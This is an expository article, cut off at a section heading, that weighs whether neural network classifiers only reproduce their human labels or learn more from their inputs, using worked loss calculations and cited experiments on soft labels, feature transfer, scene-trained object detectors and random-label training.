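# Whether neural networks only distil human labels, and what that means for how they generalise

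## How classifiers are trained, and what the claim says

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers usually start with random values for the parameters and have a computer adjust them in many small steps, until the function's outputs on a set of examples are close to the outputs they want. Networks trained this way transcribe speech, sort photographs and write text. Researchers disagree about what such a network has learned by the end of training.

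According to the label view, a network learns only the judgements of the people who labelled its training data, because training only optimises a score and their labels set that score. The network then has no basis for classifying kinds of input those people never judged, so it fails on them. According to the main rival, the representation view, training builds knowledge about the inputs that is not in the labels. According to the shortcut view, networks learn real patterns in the data, but often not the ones people intend. All three views rely on a few technical facts about how training works, and much of the dispute is about what those facts imply.

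### The training loop

A classifier is a network that takes an input, such as an image, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. A training example's label is the class that a person, or a procedure people designed, has given it. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild 2026), an essay on what machine learning implies for theories of human learning, uses the simplest case, in which a system is given pictures marked "cat" or "non-cat" and has to classify both those and new pictures correctly.

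The network receives an image as a list of pixel values and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the layer before. The pattern of activity in these layers is the network's representation of the image, and a feature is a property of the image that some part of the representation responds to. There is evidence that early layers in vision networks respond to edges and textures and later ones to parts of objects. Rothschild is less sure that this holds in other domains.

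The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities q:

q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. The largest value is the classifier's confidence. Because the values add up to one for any input, a classifier whose only labels are "wolf" and "husky" will divide all its probability between those two, even when given a photograph of a teapot.

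Classifiers are usually trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, justifies this choice statistically on the grounds that minimising the loss is the same as finding the parameters under which the recorded labels are most probable.

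Training adjusts the parameters by gradient descent. The computer works out how the loss on some examples would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) gives the gradient at the logits as the network's probabilities minus the label, where the label is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the rest. If the label is "wolf" and the network gives "wolf" a probability of 0.5, the step pushes the wolf logit up with strength 0.5. At a probability of 0.99, the strength is only 0.01. The parameters stay fixed once training ends.

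### Ten labellers and one picture

Suppose ten people look at a photograph of a grey, prick-eared animal in the snow. Seven of them say "wolf" and three say "husky". Let q be the probability that a two-class network gives to "wolf". The average loss over the ten labels is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

At q = 0.5 the average loss is 0.69. At q = 0.99 it is 1.39, because each of the three husky labels contributes a loss of 4.6. The lowest value, about 0.61, is at q = 0.7, the only point where the slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero. The pushes on the logit also balance there. Each of the seven wolf labels pushes it up by 0.3 and each of the three husky labels pushes it down by 0.7, for a total of 2.1 in each direction.

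This result holds in general. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) splits the cross-entropy into two terms. The first is the entropy of the labellers' answers, which measures how much they disagree. No network can reduce it, and it accounts for the 0.61 that remains in the example. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the labellers' and is zero only when the two are the same. The ideal network therefore reproduces the spread of labels. The animal's true species does not enter the formula, so even if the animal was a husky, the minimum is still at 0.7 for "wolf". This is about as much support as the mathematics alone can give the label view.

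Real training departs from the ideal because most datasets keep only one label per picture. If the curators keep the majority vote, the loss for the photograph becomes −ln q, which keeps falling until q = 1. Training therefore pushes the network towards certainty even where the labellers disagreed. Measuring the difference requires many people's labels for each image. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people (about 51 per image) on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They found that ordinary classifiers often shared people's top guess but spread the rest of their probability differently, and that training on the full human spread brought the two distributions closer.

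Singh and colleagues later compared the two kinds of target on about 1,100 of these images, chosen to include many contested ones. Training on the full spread of human answers instead of the majority vote reduced the divergence between the model's answers and the human ones from 0.596 to 0.406, while accuracy was about 78% with both. They trained only a small final part on top of a frozen network, so the result covers only how the answer is read from an existing representation.

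The loss need not include the full spread of human votes at every step. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that drawing one vote at random each time gives the same loss on average, and their experiments support this. Measured against the full spread, networks trained on single sampled votes reached a loss of 0.505, compared with 0.510 for those trained on whole spreads and 0.728 for those trained on majority votes. When they shuffled the spreads among the images, accuracy dropped to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

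Peterson and colleagues also reported that training on the spread of human votes improved accuracy on less familiar pictures, from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set that used zebras for "horse" and gazelles for "deer". *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) objects that earlier studies of such gains did not separate two effects, since collecting new votes also changes which class gets the most votes for some images. Part of the gain may therefore come from more accurate single labels.

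### Inputs outside the training data

The training loss is an average over training examples, so inputs outside the training set do not affect it. Two networks could give the same outputs for every wolf and husky in the training set but differ on a photograph of a fox, with one giving "wolf" a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.5. Their losses would be identical, so the loss alone does not determine which network gradient descent produces.

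*Dynamics to decision* (2026) states this limit exactly. It proves that the best possible classifier matches the true class probabilities "almost surely", which means everywhere except on a set of inputs that has probability zero in the data. The match extends to every point of a region only if inputs can occur throughout that region and both the classifier and the true probabilities are continuous there. The theorem does not apply to regions where the data cannot contain inputs.

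Inputs of a kind that was rare or absent in training are off-distribution. A network's response to them must depend on its architecture, the training procedure, and the examples that the training data did include. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, connects this to the "no free lunch" theorem, an old result showing that no learning algorithm beats any other on unobserved cases, averaged over every possible distribution of data. Every method that works in practice has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to extend the examples in some ways and not in others.

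Models that satisfy the same training objective equally well can behave differently off-distribution, which Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), following D'Amour and colleagues, call underspecification. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they fine-tuned a speech recogniser six times on the same 460 hours of read English. Each run started from the same parameters, and only the random seed changed, which affected the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On recordings from a different collection, they spread over 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the first collection had the highest on the second. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), an earlier paper on language networks, reviews a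 more extreme case from simple synthetic tasks. Every run scored above 99% on familiar test items, but scores on unfamiliar ones ranged from near 0% to over 90%.

Networks can behave predictably even on inputs unlike their training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text and found that, as inputs grew less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards one constant answer. This constant was often close to the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore the input. For a classifier, that answer is the average of the training labels. If 60% of the training pictures were labelled "wolf", the output would tend to drift towards 0.6 for "wolf".

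Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to weaker activity in the later layers when inputs are unfamiliar. The constant terms that each layer adds to its result then dominated the output, and those constants encoded roughly the average label. This fits the label view in one respect, since the fallback comes from the labels. But the fallback is a low-confidence answer, while the label view's best-known example is a classifier that names an object in noise with near-certainty. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to change the classifier's answer, and they do not claim to know exactly when the drift can be relied on.

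### Two senses of "distillation", and several of "label"

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave "distillation" its technical meaning in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. They divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. This flattens the distribution, so the teacher's smaller probabilities have more effect on training. On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors, a small network trained only on the labels made 146, and a small network that also had to match the teacher's softened outputs made 74.

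They then removed every 3 from the student's training material. The student got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, but only 14 after they raised a single number in it, the constant for the class "3". They chose the new value using the test set, so the figure of 14 is slightly optimistic. The student could still learn about 3s from the teacher's outputs on other digits, because some 2s look more like a 3 than others do, and the teacher gave those 2s a higher probability of being a 3.

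In the loose sense, distillation is any transfer of existing judgements into a model. The claim that networks "only distil human labels" uses the word this way, with people as the teacher. Peterson and colleagues draw the same comparison, which is fair up to a point. However, a teacher network gives a probability for every class on any image, fine enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, while an annotator gives only a one-word label. The fine-grained probabilities in the digit experiment came from training the teacher, not from anyone's labels. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a lot can pass from one network to another, but poor evidence about how much passes from people to a network.

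The word "label" is even more ambiguous. In the narrow sense, it means a class that an annotator chose. Hernandez-Garcia complains that deep learning researchers have narrowed "supervised learning" to this case, and he quotes a standard textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues in which the term also covers targets that a machine collected. In a wider sense, a label is any target that people made. For example, a language model learns to predict each word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. The label is the actual next word, which somebody wrote as part of the text and not as an annotation. Rothschild uses the term more widely still, to include the random noise that a program adds to a picture and an image generator learns to predict, and the eventual result of a game of chess.

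What the label view claims depends on what counts as a label. If labels are the classes annotators assign, the claim is specific and testable, but it leaves out self-supervised learning, which takes its targets from the data itself. If the next word of human text also counts, the claim covers language models, but "only what the labels hold" then means only what is in a vast body of human writing, which rules out much less. If the outcome of a chess game counts too, a network could learn nothing beyond what its labels hold and still owe very little to anyone's judgement. Anyone who argues from annotators' labels to a conclusion about all neural networks therefore has to state where the meaning of "label" widens.

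### The parts of the claim

The full argument combines three claims: that networks are goal-seeking optimisers, that they contain only the information in their labels, and that they therefore fail on inputs outside the training distribution. People tend to assert these claims together, but each needs its own evidence.

"Networks are optimisers" may mean only that training optimises, which is true by construction because gradient descent is designed to lower the loss. It does not follow that the trained network itself minimises anything. When a statistician fits a straight line to some points by least squares, the fitting minimises the squared error, but the finished line only gives a predicted value for each input. Similarly, a trained classifier does not minimise the loss when it runs. Its parameters are fixed, and it computes an output from an input without access to a label. Rothschild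 separates training from running in much the same way, and adds that slow, error-driven training can produce a system whose fast processing looks nothing like the training.

A stronger reading is that the trained network itself compares options against some objective when it runs. Such a network is usually called a learned optimiser. A fixed function can do this (a chess program's code is fixed, and it searches through moves), but training by gradient descent doesn't guarantee it. "Blind pursuit of a score" is a reasonable description of training, but applying it to trained networks requires evidence about particular networks.

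The goal-seeking part of the claim is also hard to reconcile with the part about labels, because a pure copy of other people's judgements has no goal of its own. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made this argument in a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*. He said that language models mimic people and so have no goal, since predicting the next word does not change anything in the world. Patel answered that a model which had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting the problems right, and Sutton allowed that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof. Whoever is right about language models, Sutton's position is coherent because he accepts something close to the label view and denies the goals. Someone who asserts both has to explain where the goal comes from if the network contains only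 copied answers.

The claim's conclusion about generalisation does not follow from the human origin of the labels. If a laboratory replaced the ten labellers with a DNA test, so that every label in the wolf and husky collection was correct, the loss would still contain no term for the fox, and networks would still be free to differ off-distribution. A network can also get inputs right that nobody ever judged, if it happens to extend its labels as people would have done.

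Going from "holds only its labels" to "fails on new inputs" requires the further premise that nothing except the labels shapes what the network does with an unfamiliar input. The training loop gives some reason to doubt this premise. The label enters each update only as the difference between the network's probabilities and the recorded class. To calculate the change in the parameters, the computer multiplies that difference by a measure of how each parameter affects the logits for this particular image. Two photographs with the same label and predicted probabilities will therefore generally move the parameters in different directions.

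## The case that networks only pass on human judgements

Defenders of the label view can accept that photographs, as well as labels, shape a network's parameters. They argue that the labels determine which parts of a photograph training rewards the network for using. A picture of a wolf may also contain snow, shadows or a fence, but the loss falls only when the network gets better at producing the word that a person attached to the picture. On this account, the pictures are raw material, and people have already decided what they show.

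Hardly anyone in the literature makes the whole argument, though. Philosophers and social scientists mostly argue that any judgement in these systems comes from people, and some of them deny outright that the systems have goals. A short paper on information theory gives the clearest statement of the claim that labels limit what a network can learn.

### Reckoning and judgment

In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith divided intelligence into two kinds. In a talk summary, he described "reckoning" as the calculative rationality that computers excel at, and "judgment" as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes his fuller definitions. A reckoning system manipulates representations that people can interpret as being about the world,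 but it cannot hold those representations to account. A system with judgment can distinguish an object from a description of it, and it "defers" to the world when its representation conflicts with the world.

In a passage that Keer quotes, Smith imagines a user who tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick because it has no way to tell the stick the user meant apart from whatever is in slot A.

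A classifier has a similar limitation. If a DNA test showed that the animal in the ten labellers' photograph was a husky, the seven who said "wolf" would take back their answer, because they were trying to say what the animal was. The classifier would still be trained to match the old labels until somebody changed them.

Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgement does not imply a limit on how well a system that only reckons can perform. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and predictions of protein structure among the achievements of reckoning.

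Smith also thought that neural networks had overcome the main failing of earlier AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers gave their systems ready-made symbols for objects and properties. Hauser's review of the book describes these hand-coded systems as "merely registering human registrations", where to register something is to pick it out as an object of some kind. Neural networks start from pixels and combine huge numbers of weak correlations, and Smith took their success as evidence that the world has far more detail than human concepts capture. In Hauser's account, Smith objected to the last step, in which a network reduces all this detail to a tag on an image or a credit score. So Smith supports the claim that the categories are people's own, but not that the labels are all a network contains.

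Mitchell goes further in the case of language models. Smith held that dividing the world into objects is itself an achievement of intelligence. She argues that language models receive that achievement ready-made in human text, and so are "built entirely upon the achievements of human intelligence". Her claim is about where the models' material comes from, so they could still contain something else. Mathematics textbooks also build on earlier mathematics, and some contain new theorems.

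### Knowledge taken from people's work

In *The Nooscope manifested*, Pasquinelli and Joler (2020) describe machine learning as "knowledge extractivism", in which companies take knowledge out of people's work and build it into a machine. Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that became the standard test for image recognition. Its makers downloaded pictures from the web, took their categories from an existing database of English words, and paid anonymous workers a few cents per task to match the two. One category, "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person", contained about a hundred arbitrary pictures of people, so a network trained on it could learn only which people someone had put there.

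Pasquinelli and Joler extend the point well beyond annotation. They write that training data always represent human skills and activities, and that even scientific datasets depend on the labour of planning experiments and organising laboratories. This is true, but it doesn't show that networks only pass on human judgements. One of their examples is the temperature record behind climate models. People built the thermometers and decided where to put them, but the readings didn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a network trained on the record might find a pattern that no scientist had noticed.

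They would probably agree. They compare machine learning to the microscope and the telescope, as an instrument of "knowledge magnification" that can find patterns in more data than people could examine. They also describe how engineers at Google ran an image classifier in reverse to make pictures of its classes, and found that its dumbbells always had a human arm attached. The annotators had supplied only the word "dumbbell", so the network must have picked up the arm from the photographs, presumably because so many of them showed somebody lifting the weight.

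Pasquinelli and Joler do side with the label view on novelty. They argue that a classifier cannot recognise an anomaly that appears for the first time, such as an unusual obstacle on the road or a new metaphor in a poem, and they call this "the undetection of the new".

*The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post by François Chollet on the blog of the software library Keras, comes closer to the full argument. Chollet wrote that engineers annotate examples to get a network to map data to human concepts on those specific examples. He described this mapping as "like a dim image in a mirror", a sketch of a concept that people formed through living in a body. He warned that the network will break in absurd ways when shown anything that departs from its training data.

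He explained the breakage geometrically. A network fits a smooth surface to its training points, and that surface is reliable only where the points are dense. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the labels coming from humans.

Chollet also listed programming among the skills that would stay out of reach however much data engineers collected. That forecast was wrong. His later book chapter, *Future of AI*, keeps the mirror metaphor and extends the argument to language models, which he compares to a fixed database of patterns and small programs. A defender of the label view can answer that people wrote the code the models trained on, but this uses "label" in the wide sense, in which any human text counts.

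### Language models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, make the most developed case for seeing language models as carriers of human knowledge. They argue that the models give people access to information that other people have accumulated, as writing, print and internet search did before them, and that it is a mistake to treat them primarily as intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers for its further training.

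The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the idea more bluntly in 2024, describing asking an AI as "asking the average data labeler". The word "average" is a problem, because a summary of many people's judgements can be better than any of the judgements in it. Farrell and colleagues compare language models to market prices, which condense what many buyers and sellers know into something none of them could have worked out alone. They say the same of election results and economic statistics, and they expect that language models could help find patterns "invisible to any particular human". If they are right, a network trained entirely on human judgements could reach conclusions that no human had reached. The claim that networks only pass on human judgements would then have to mean that everything in them derives from the human record, which is much harder to test.

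Farrell and colleagues are more pessimistic about unfamiliar cases. Training rewards a model for being right on average, so they expect it to be least accurate in situations that were rare in the data or entirely new. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) adds that there may be no sign that a model has reached such a situation. But it also says that some of a model's internal abstractions may not match any human concept, which is hard to reconcile with the view that networks only distil human labels. It also states that language models are not optimisers, so anyone who cites the cultural-technology argument for the full claim has to drop the part about goals.

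### How much a label can teach

In *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision*, Song, Stewart and colleagues (2017) derive a limit on how much a network can learn from labels. They imagine a network that learns features one at a time, and calculate how much each new feature helps to predict the labels.

They measure this in bits. The entropy of the labels, H(Y), is the average uncertainty about an image's label before anyone looks at the image. If wolves and huskies are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit, the equivalent of one yes-or-no question. With 1,000 equally likely classes, it is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. H(Y | f) is the uncertainty that remains once the value of feature f is known. The signal of the k-th feature is the further drop in uncertainty that it brings when the network has already learned the other k − 1:

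signal(f_k) = H(Y | f_1, …, f_{k−1}) − H(Y | f_1, …, f_k)

Suppose that ear shape alone removes 0.8 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the labels in the wolf and husky collection. If the network learns ear shape first, muzzle length, coat colour and all other features can together remove only the remaining 0.2 bits, however informative each would have been alone.

When the signals of all k features are added together, the second term for each feature cancels the first term for the next. What remains is

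signal(f_1) + … + signal(f_k) = H(Y) − H(Y | f_1, …, f_k) ≤ H(Y)

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty cannot be negative. If k numbers add up to at most H(Y), the smallest is at most H(Y)/k. With 1,000 equally likely classes and 1,000 features, at least one feature has a signal of no more than about 0.01 bit. Collecting more images of the same classes does not help, because H(Y) does not depend on the number of examples. Song and colleagues call this "feature competition".

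An older paper, *Varieties of Helmholtz Machines*, makes a related argument about how much a network can learn about the right parameters from each training case. A network trained to predict a label can learn no more than the number of predictable bits in that label. If it has to account for the input itself, the limit is instead the redundancy in the input, which is typically much greater, though the paper adds that this extra information may be irrelevant to the labels.

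Song and colleagues tested feature competition on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. They trained a network using only the label of the digit on the left. Then they froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its features to identify the digit on the right.

In the first version of the experiment, they replaced the left digit with noise in a chosen share of the pictures, and made the right digit match the left in another chosen share. The right digit could therefore help with the training task only when the left was unreadable and the two tended to match. This let them calculate the right digit's signal exactly. The more often the left digit was readable, the worse the features were for naming the right digit. Across all settings, accuracy on the right digit correlated with the calculated signal at 0.92.

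In the second version, the left digit was always readable and the right digit was random, so its signal was zero. They compared a classifier trained on the left labels with three networks that used no digit labels. One was an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct a picture from a compressed version. The other two were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones.

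| Source of the features | Accuracy on the right digit after training | Accuracy with untrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the left digit's label | 67.93% | 84.31% |
| Autoencoder | 89.95% | 82.18% |
| Standard GAN | 90.38% | 82.27% |
| Wasserstein GAN (a later variant) | 91.37% | 84.97% |

The untrained figures are high because random weights scramble a picture without losing much of the information in it. Training on the left labels then lowered the classifier's accuracy on the right digit by 16 percentage points, which means that training removed information the random weights had preserved. This is the paper's best experimental evidence for the label view.

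However, guessing would have scored only about 10%, so the 68% score shows that the classifier's features still held a good deal of information about the right digit, even though the labels had contained none. Even here, the network held more than what was in its labels. The experiment supports the weaker claim that training on labels does not add information that doesn't help predict them.

The GAN results also show that a network can learn a great deal from a target with few bits. The network that judges pictures has only two classes, real and artificial, so its labels carry 1 bit. But its task keeps changing. Once the other network matches real pictures on every feature found so far, those features no longer help to tell the two apart, and a new feature can provide up to the full bit. Song and colleagues note that competition returns if the judging network gets too far ahead. An ordinary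 classifier's labels stay the same throughout training, so its task does not change in this way.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound is relevant to learning only if features with more signal are easier for networks to learn. Song and colleagues introduce this as an assumption ("if we are willing to believe"), and their correlation of 0.92 supports it for two digits in a small network. But even a feature that saves only 0.01 bit per image saves 10,000 bits over a million images. Whether gradient descent picks up such a small, steady gain depends on the architecture and the length of training, and the bound covers neither. Each feature's signal also depends on the order in which the network learns its features, but gradient descent adjusts them all at once.

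A more serious gap concerns the intermediate features a network needs to compute its answer. Suppose each picture shows two arrows, each pointing up or down at random, and the label is "same" or "different". The left arrow's direction doesn't help predict the label by itself, so if the network learns it first, its signal is zero. The right arrow's direction then gets the full bit, and the two signals add up to 1 bit, as the bound requires. But the network needs both directions to get the label right reliably, and one of them has no signal.

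The same applies on a larger scale. To recognise a wolf by its ears, a network may need thousands of detectors for edges and curves. Once the network has the ear feature, these detectors add nothing further to the prediction, so their signal is zero. Gradient descent builds them anyway, because it adjusts them as parts of one calculation that ends in the label. H(Y) limits how much the final answer can convey, but even a 1-bit answer can come from a very long calculation. Song and colleagues' assumption does, however, fit harder versions of the arrow puzzle better. Gradient descent usually fails to learn a label that depends on whether an even number of several dozen arrows point up.

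It also matters that the right digit was random, because this made the signal exactly zero, which rarely happens in photographs. A wolf's ears, muzzle, legs and surroundings tend to occur together, so a feature that helps to predict the label "wolf" probably also carries information about things that nobody labelled. It remains unsettled how much of this structure networks learn from labels alone. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), it is "not clear to what extent" the intermediate features capture the structure in the data that makes classification possible.

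### Predictions about mistakes, noise and unfamiliar data

The strongest form of the label view predicts that a network cannot be right where its labellers were consistently wrong. If annotators always call one breed of husky a wolf, the network will too, and more pictures with the same mistake will only make it more confident. But if annotators mislabel one wolf in five at random, the network minimises its loss by giving "wolf" a probability of 0.8, so its top answer is still correct. A network that corrects random mistakes is therefore not evidence against the view, and studies of inherited labelling errors have to separate random mistakes from consistent ones.

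If networks only pass on human judgements, a classifier's answer to a noise image should have no basis in anyone's judgement, because no annotator has judged such a picture. This does not imply that the answer will be confident, and the drift that Kang and colleagues measured would usually make it unconfident. Someone who cites a near-certain answer to noise as proof of the label view still has to explain the certainty.

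If this view is right, accuracy on unfamiliar data should fall as inputs move away from the cases people judged, and only new judgements should restore it. In the narrow sense of "label", training without annotators should also produce nothing useful. The autoencoder's 90% counts against this, although its test digits were of the same kind as its training digits. Song and colleagues expected training without labels to have the greater potential because their bound does not apply to it, and self-supervised models trained on large collections of photographs test that expectation. If those models do well, defenders of the label view can reply that people took and chose the photographs, but they would then be replacing their claim about what people judged with one about what people recorded.

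## The case that networks learn more than their labels contain

The representation view comes from research on how a learning program should describe its inputs. Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent surveyed that research in *Representation Learning* (2013) and argued that a good description separates the factors that produced an input. A photograph of a wolf depends on the animal's shape, its pose, the light and the camera's position, and every pixel mixes these together. The label "wolf" depends on very few of them, so a program that has already separated the factors should need only a few labels to learn the word.

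At the time, this was largely an argument for training without labels. In his thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) recounts how, from 2006, researchers got deep networks to work by training them one layer at a time. By 2012, faster chips let them train all the layers together on labelled photographs, with far better results. Supporters of the representation view now had to show that a network learns about its inputs even when labels are its only target.

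### How labels could teach more than they hold

Supporters accept that labels guide training, but they think most of what a network learns comes from the inputs. The usual ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. At roughly 10 bits per label, the labels total 1.6 megabytes, about the size of one phone photograph. The pixels take up vastly more space, though most of that is useless detail, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own. But a network can only have learned the shape of a wolf's ears from the pixels, and the same is true of the arms that appeared on the dumbbells when Google's engineers used a network to generate images of them.

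The more ambitious part of the argument is that the easiest way for a network to learn to predict the labels will often be to model whatever produced the inputs. A few causes, such as an animal's shape and the direction of the light, account for an enormous number of pixel patterns, so a network that represents the causes can be simpler than one that handles each pattern separately.

Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study a simplified model in which each input is a mixture of patterns and the label depends on how many of the relevant patterns are present. The label can depend on whether that number is odd, which makes it a parity problem, a kind on which gradient descent usually fails. They prove that a two-layer network can learn such labels if each relevant pattern is also somewhat correlated with the label on its own. If every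 pattern appears independently half the time, no efficient method in a broad class that includes ordinary gradient descent can do even slightly better than guessing.

The labelling rule is the same in both cases and only the inputs differ, so the labels alone don't determine what a network can learn. This doesn't refute the bound Song and colleagues derived, because the structure that makes learning possible here is a correlation between patterns and labels.

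### Objects in a network trained on scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network on 2.4 million photographs, each labelled as one of 205 kinds of place, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". None of the labels named the objects in the pictures. To find out what the network relied on, they took photographs it classified correctly and removed the least important piece, one at a time, until the network got the answer wrong. When they divided the photographs along the outlines of objects, the bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms and a bookcase in 96% of the bookshops.

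They then examined the network's units, the individual numbers that each layer computes. For every unit, they collected the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly, and asked crowdworkers to name what the regions had in common and mark any that didn't fit. In the last layer that preserves position in the image, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The network had never received an object label, yet it had more object detectors than a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's object labels.

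The labels still influenced which objects the network learned. Zhou and colleagues counted the units for each object and found that the counts correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling places apart (0.84) than with how common it was in photographs (0.54). Annotators call a room a bedroom because they see the bed, so the network may only have reconstructed the reasons for their labels, as a defender of the label view could argue. But the annotators never wrote those reasons down, and the network had to find them in the pixels.

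The role of the other 115 units is less clear. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units may reflect incomplete learning, or may represent textures and parts, complementing the units that detect objects. The crowdworkers also saw only the regions that activated each unit most strongly, so a unit they named "lamp" may respond more weakly to quite different things.

### Features that carry over to other classes

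If a network learned only its labels, what it learned from one set of classes should be of little use for another. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested this layer by layer in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two groups of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the lower layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other group.

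A new network with one or two copied layers did as well as one trained entirely on its own classes. Accuracy fell as the researchers copied more layers, but the old labels explained only part of the drop. Accuracy also fell when they froze a network's own layers up to the middle and retrained the rest on the same classes, because neighbouring layers had adapted to one another and retraining didn't restore the fit between them. Specialisation to the old classes was the main cause of the drop from copying only at layers six and seven.

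A random division puts similar classes in both groups, including six or seven kinds of cat in each. Yosinski and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with man-made things in one group and natural things in the other. With the most layers copied, accuracy was 25 percentage points below that of a network trained on the target classes, compared with 8 points for the random division. Features learned from distant classes still did better than untrained ones. Untrained weights had worked well in Song and colleagues' digit experiment, but here accuracy was close to chance with three or more untrained layers. Yosinski and colleagues caution that other training settings might do better, since their network with three untrained layers failed to learn at all.

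When the copied layers kept learning, the new network beat one trained from scratch by 1.6 points on average, even though the new classes had about 645,000 images of their own. Longer training didn't explain the gain, because networks trained for just as long on a single set of classes showed no such improvement.

Proponents of this view also point out that the first layer of almost any network trained on photographs contains the same detectors for edges at various angles and blobs of colour. These detectors appear with different datasets and training targets, including targets that involve no labels, so they most likely come from the photographs.

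The representations of later networks can be reused to learn new tasks much faster. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had people sort 120 photographs by a property they weren't told, such as how metallic the pictured object was, with feedback after each photograph. They gave the same task to simple linear models that read the frozen representations of 86 pretrained networks. Almost all of these models did better than chance, and the best did as well as the people. Many of the 86 networks had learned from captions or without labels, so the result is evidence about networks in general more than about classifiers.

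### Training on random labels

Random labels provide the clearest test because they contain no information about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) gave each training image a randomly chosen class. A network can fit such labels only by memorising them, so on the label view it should learn nothing useful for other tasks.

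Researchers trained a VGG16 network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 other pictures. It often learned the second set faster than a network trained from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Training tends to make a network's weights larger, which can itself speed up later learning, so the researchers shrank the weights back to their original size and found that the advantage remained.

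Their explanation starts from the statistics of small patches of an image. Let x be a patch with average μ, and w the weights of a unit in the first layer. The two covariance matrices are

Σ_x = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ] and Σ_w = E[wwᵀ]

Σ_x describes how the pixels in a patch vary together. Its eigenvectors are the independent patterns of variation, and each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along its eigenvector. Maennel and colleagues prove that, after training on random labels, Σ_w has the same eigenvectors as Σ_x. The proof assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero and that the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Random labels and gradient descent don't introduce a preferred direction either, so any preferred direction in the trained weights has to come from the inputs. In experiments on real photographs, the match was approximate but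 clear.

To check that this alignment caused the faster learning, they replaced the trained first-layer weights of a small network with random ones drawn from a distribution with the same covariance. The random weights recovered nearly all of the gain. They also calculated starting weights directly from the images, layer by layer, without using any labels. After 100 steps of training on real labels, a network with ordinary starting weights scored 31% on test images, while one with three calculated layers scored 40%. After 1,000 steps, the scores were 53% and 56%.

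The early layers of these networks therefore learned how neighbouring pixels vary together, even though the labels contained no information about the images. This is much less than learning what a wolf looks like, and the benefit was mostly faster training. In the VGG16 example, networks that started with random labels ended up with lower test accuracy on real ones. With other settings, training on random labels even slowed the later training on real ones, because many units in the later layers had become so specialised that they stopped responding to new pictures.

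### A board that the network never saw

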